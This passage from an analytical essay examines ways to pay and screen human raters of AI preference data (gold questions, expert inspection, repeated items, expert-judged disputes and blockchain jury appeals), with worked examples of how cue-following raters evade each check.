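Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions whose answers are certain and that resemble the rest of the work. If people split evenly between two responses, a rater's choice doesn't show how carefully the rater read them. To find suitable pairs, they use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer each response, and keep the pairs with probabilities closest to 0 or 1. Among the tenth of pairs where the reward model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

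This method could go badly wrong in the running example, as an answer key based on consensus could. If most raters followed the cue, a reward model trained on their choices may give the cue's answer high confidence even where it's wrong. If the answer key always matches the cue, cue-followers are marked right on every gold question and checkers on only 90%. Comparing the model with recorded labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the people who supplied them may have followed the same cue.

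Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts could filter the model's shortlist. An expert who looks up the answers would catch the wrong ones but might discard those pairs instead of correcting the key. If discarding them left only 2% of gold questions with a misleading cue, B would have to exceed 20.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of responses and picked the safer response in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. Half the participants saw two pairs that the reward model had selected, and the other half saw the same pairs with an added sentence saying which response to choose. Participants earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got both right. The table shows their accuracy on the other seven pairs:

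| Type of gold question | People who got both right | People who got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the gold questions were more accurate on the rest, so gold scores can help a buyer find good raters. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because it had no group without one. The evidence that ordinary-looking gold questions work better is also weak. With 45 people in each half and seven other pairs per person, chance could easily produce a 4-point difference between the two gaps.

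The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too. In one, about smuggling weapons through customs, participants chose between a response that suggested a hiding place and one that advised against trying. They could get that right just by reading both responses. Two gold questions are also very few, since someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens, or up to a hundred.

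### How much an expert has to inspect

A buyer without an answer key can have an expert spot-check answers instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how many answers the expert would need to inspect. Both this paper and the one on gold questions use a principal-agent model, in which a principal (here, the company) hires an agent (the rater) and can't directly observe how hard the agent works. The rater decides what share of the items to judge carefully and tosses a coin on the rest.

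Careless work is hard to detect when raters are judging preferences, because careful people disagree too. Suppose 80% of people prefer the same response in every pair, and experts split the same way. A rater who is always careful will agree with an expert on 68% of pairs. One who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs will agree on 64.4%. To tell these two raters apart with a 10% chance of mistaking either one for the other, the expert would have to inspect about 1,100 pairs.

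Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum number of answers per rater that would have to be inspected in four real preference datasets, on the generous assumption that the inspector knows what share of people prefer each response. Three of the datasets needed between 100 and 500 inspected answers per rater to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater judges 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to re-judge several hundred of them. The researchers point out that the company could then just hire the experts to do the labeling, although it would still need a way to assess them.

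The paper also compares paying a bonus to raters who reach a certain score on the inspected answers with paying in proportion to that score. As the number of inspected answers n grows, both schemes get closer to what the company could achieve if it observed quality directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with proportional pay. Going from 100 inspected answers to 1,000 therefore removes about three-quarters of the shortfall with the bonus and nine-tenths with proportional pay.

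The threshold does worse because raters adjust to it. More inspection makes the score more accurate, so a rater can aim closer to the threshold and still expect to pass. Some bonuses therefore still depend on luck, and raters who dislike risk want higher pay to accept it. The bonus B for each correct gold answer is a form of proportional pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues note, however, that a threshold gives the company clearer control over the level of quality that raters choose.

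### Asking the same rater twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose replacing the expert with the rater. The buyer shows some pairs twice and counts how often the rater gives the same answer both times. If a rater judges a share η of the items carefully, the chance of a repeated answer is:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.2, a rater who is always careful repeats 90% of their answers, and one who tosses a coin on a fifth of the items repeats 82%. Telling them apart with the same 10% chance of error takes about 120 repeated pairs instead of 1,100 expert judgments. A rater who disagrees with everyone else can still be perfectly consistent, so the method doesn't penalise dissent.

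But a rater who always follows the surface cue is consistent too. In the running example, cue-followers and checkers both repeat 100% of their answers, or 74.5% if both give the opposite of their intended answer 15% of the time. No number of repeated items will separate them. The model of Liu, Wang and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that careless raters answer at random.

Paying for consistency could discourage a rater who follows cues from starting to check. Someone who checks a random half of the items each time they appear will sometimes correct a misleading cue on one showing and follow it on the other. This lowers their consistency to 95%, below what it would be if they never checked.

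Raters who are making an effort can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one person who rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and another who rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers think there was nothing in the greeting to have a preference about. The reply about Kanye could seem either balanced or evasive, so a careful rater might score it differently on different days.

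They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. In the example above, that many repeats would usually identify a rater who tosses a coin on every item, but not one who does so on a fifth of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how labels change when a buyer removes inconsistent raters. In their dataset, about 100 people had rated how harmful various prompts were. According to the paper, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes repeatedly drawing panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Those 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150, so the 18.6% may combine both kinds of flip. Panels of five would also reverse some close verdicts by chance.

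This part of the study measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random groups of that person's ratings. It didn't use repeated items. Someone who gives every privacy prompt the same score therefore appears more consistent than someone who separates mild cases from serious ones. The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the other half makes the labels stricter, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for valid labels, and that it's an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

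### Preferring the stronger model

Companies also collect preferences from people using their chatbots, and they can't easily give these users gold questions or repeated items. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests showing each user responses from two models, one known to be stronger. If the stronger model gives the better response 74% of the time, an attentive user should choose it on about 37 of 50 prompts, while someone who clicks at random should choose it on about 25. The company can then discard the choices of users who seem inattentive.

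Cai and Li tested this with simulated users. A reward model chose the better response for them, except when they were inattentive and chose at random. The researchers trained a model on the users' choices, with and without the fifth of users who seemed least attentive. In four comparisons, removing those users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points.

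Knowing which model is stronger gives an outside standard for judging users, but that model is better only on average. Suppose the stronger model writes in a more polished style, and a user always picks the polished response. That user chooses the stronger model on all 50 prompts, while a user who checks every answer chooses it on 37. The checker scores lower because of the 13 prompts where the weaker model was right. So the method can identify random clicking, but it can't reward someone for noticing that the usually better model has made a mistake.

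### Paying for dissent that an expert upholds

Buyers can also have an expert settle disagreements between two raters, as Labelbox describes, and base pay on the expert's decision. If the raters agree, each earns 1. If they disagree, the one the expert sides with earns a premium D and the other earns nothing.

At q = 0.3, a checker matches the peer on 93% of items and wins a dispute on the other 7%. A cue-follower matches on 97% and loses a dispute on the other 3%. This gives:

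Checker's pay = 0.93 + 0.07D − 0.02

Cue-follower's pay = 0.97

Checking pays when D exceeds 0.06 / 0.07, or about 0.86. The premium needed depends on how many peers check:

| Share of items that peers check (q) | D needed for checking to pay | Items that go to the expert | Items both raters get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
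| 0.6 | 0 | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a premium above 1.2, a rater gains by checking even if nobody else does, so nobody checking is no longer an equilibrium. Once everyone checks, there are no disputes, so the buyer pays neither premiums nor the expert.

The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that the expert never sees items on which both raters make the same mistake. A buyer would also have to send the expert a random sample of the items the raters agree on. Even a high premium can't expose mistakes that all the checkers share, for example because they rely on the same outdated reference book.

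Real raters make mistakes, so they would also create far more disputes. If everyone gives the opposite of their intended answer 15% of the time, the premium needed at q = 0.3 rises only from 0.86 to 0.88. But 28% of items go to the expert, and the cue is misleading on only about a sixth of those. If an expert's decision costs ten times what a rater earns for a match, reviews cost about 2.8 times that match payment per item, more than the two raters earn together.

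The expert's accuracy on disputed items matters more than their overall accuracy. An expert who also follows the cue on 30% of items instead of checking is still right on 97% of all items. But without slips, every dispute concerns an item with a misleading cue, so this expert gets 30% of disputes wrong. The premium needed at q = 0.3 rises to 1.5. If the expert gets 70% of disputes wrong, no premium makes checking worthwhile.

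A higher premium also encourages frivolous dissent. If a rater expects the peer to follow the cue and the expert to be right, matching pays 1 for certain, and dissenting pays D only if the dissent is correct. With D at 1.2, a rater who is more than 83% sure expects to earn more by dissenting. With D at 2, being more than 50% sure is enough, and with D at 4, being only 30% sure is enough. If D is above 2, two raters could also gain by deliberately giving opposite answers and sharing the premium. In this example, D should be between 1.2 and 2.

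### Appeals to a larger jury

Kleros, an online arbitration service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a working system of appeals that uses more jurors instead of an expert. *Accord* (2026), a paper on a competing system, describes how Kleros works. Jurors deposit tokens, and those who deposit more are more likely to be selected for a case. They vote in secret and then reveal their votes, and the option with the most votes wins. Those who voted for it earn fees and take the deposits of those who didn't. Each appeal doubles the size of the panel and adds one juror, so a panel of 3 grows to 7 and then 15.

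Kleros resembles Keynes's newspaper competition because it pays jurors for voting with the majority. According to *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020), people who can't communicate tend to choose whatever answer stands out, and Kleros assumes that in a legal dispute this will be the truth. The paper called this assumption a conjecture because no one had yet measured Kleros's error rate. Experiments in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) suggest that paying jurors for voting with the final verdict leads to correct verdicts if most jurors are well informed and the payments are set at the right level.

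If pay depends on the final verdict, an appeal can rescue a juror who was right but outvoted. Whether it does depends on how many of the new jurors check. Suppose the obvious answer is wrong, and each juror either checks and votes correctly or votes for the obvious answer:

| Size of panel | Chance of a correct verdict if 30% of jurors check | Chance of a correct verdict if 70% check |
|---|---|---|
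| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 7 | 13% | 87% |
| 15 | 5% | 95% |

If most jurors judge by appearances, each appeal makes a correct verdict less likely, just as enlarging a panel of raters does. An appeal could still help if the losing side presents evidence that persuades more jurors to check. People in a legal dispute have a reason to present such evidence, but in data labeling the only person likely to argue for the minority answer is the rater who gave it.

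UMA, another blockchain service, accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it. If someone does, token holders vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. According to *Accord*, in March 2025 one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million bet on the prediction market Polymarket. A dispute can expose a wrong answer, but whether it gets corrected depends on who decides.

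### When the expert's answer is a matter of taste

All these calculations assume that the expert's answer is correct. But a gold answer could be just the client's opinion, as with the Venezuelan worker whose clients marked him wrong for calling a phrase hateful when they disagreed. Paying him to match gold answers would give him a stronger reason to adopt the client's opinion. That may be what the client wants if the task is to apply the client's own rules, but it makes the data worse if the client wants to know what Venezuelans find hateful.

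Many preference comparisons have no right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of two responses to "What is the history of the bed?" Both describe the move from simple platforms to modern mattresses, and the researchers couldn't say which was better. Their method excludes such pairs from the gold questions, so a rater's gold score is little evidence of how carefully they judge such pairs. If one went to an expert as a dispute, the premium would go to whichever rater had guessed the expert's taste. The buyer could avoid this by letting the expert rule that neither rater is wrong and paying both as if they had agreed.

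Separating questions of fact from questions of opinion before any dispute arises would be cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity when a response has both strengths and weaknesses. They also recommend an "unsure" option that carries no penalty. A buyer could then use gold questions and premiums only for accuracy, where an expert can look up the answer, and pay a flat fee for opinions about style.
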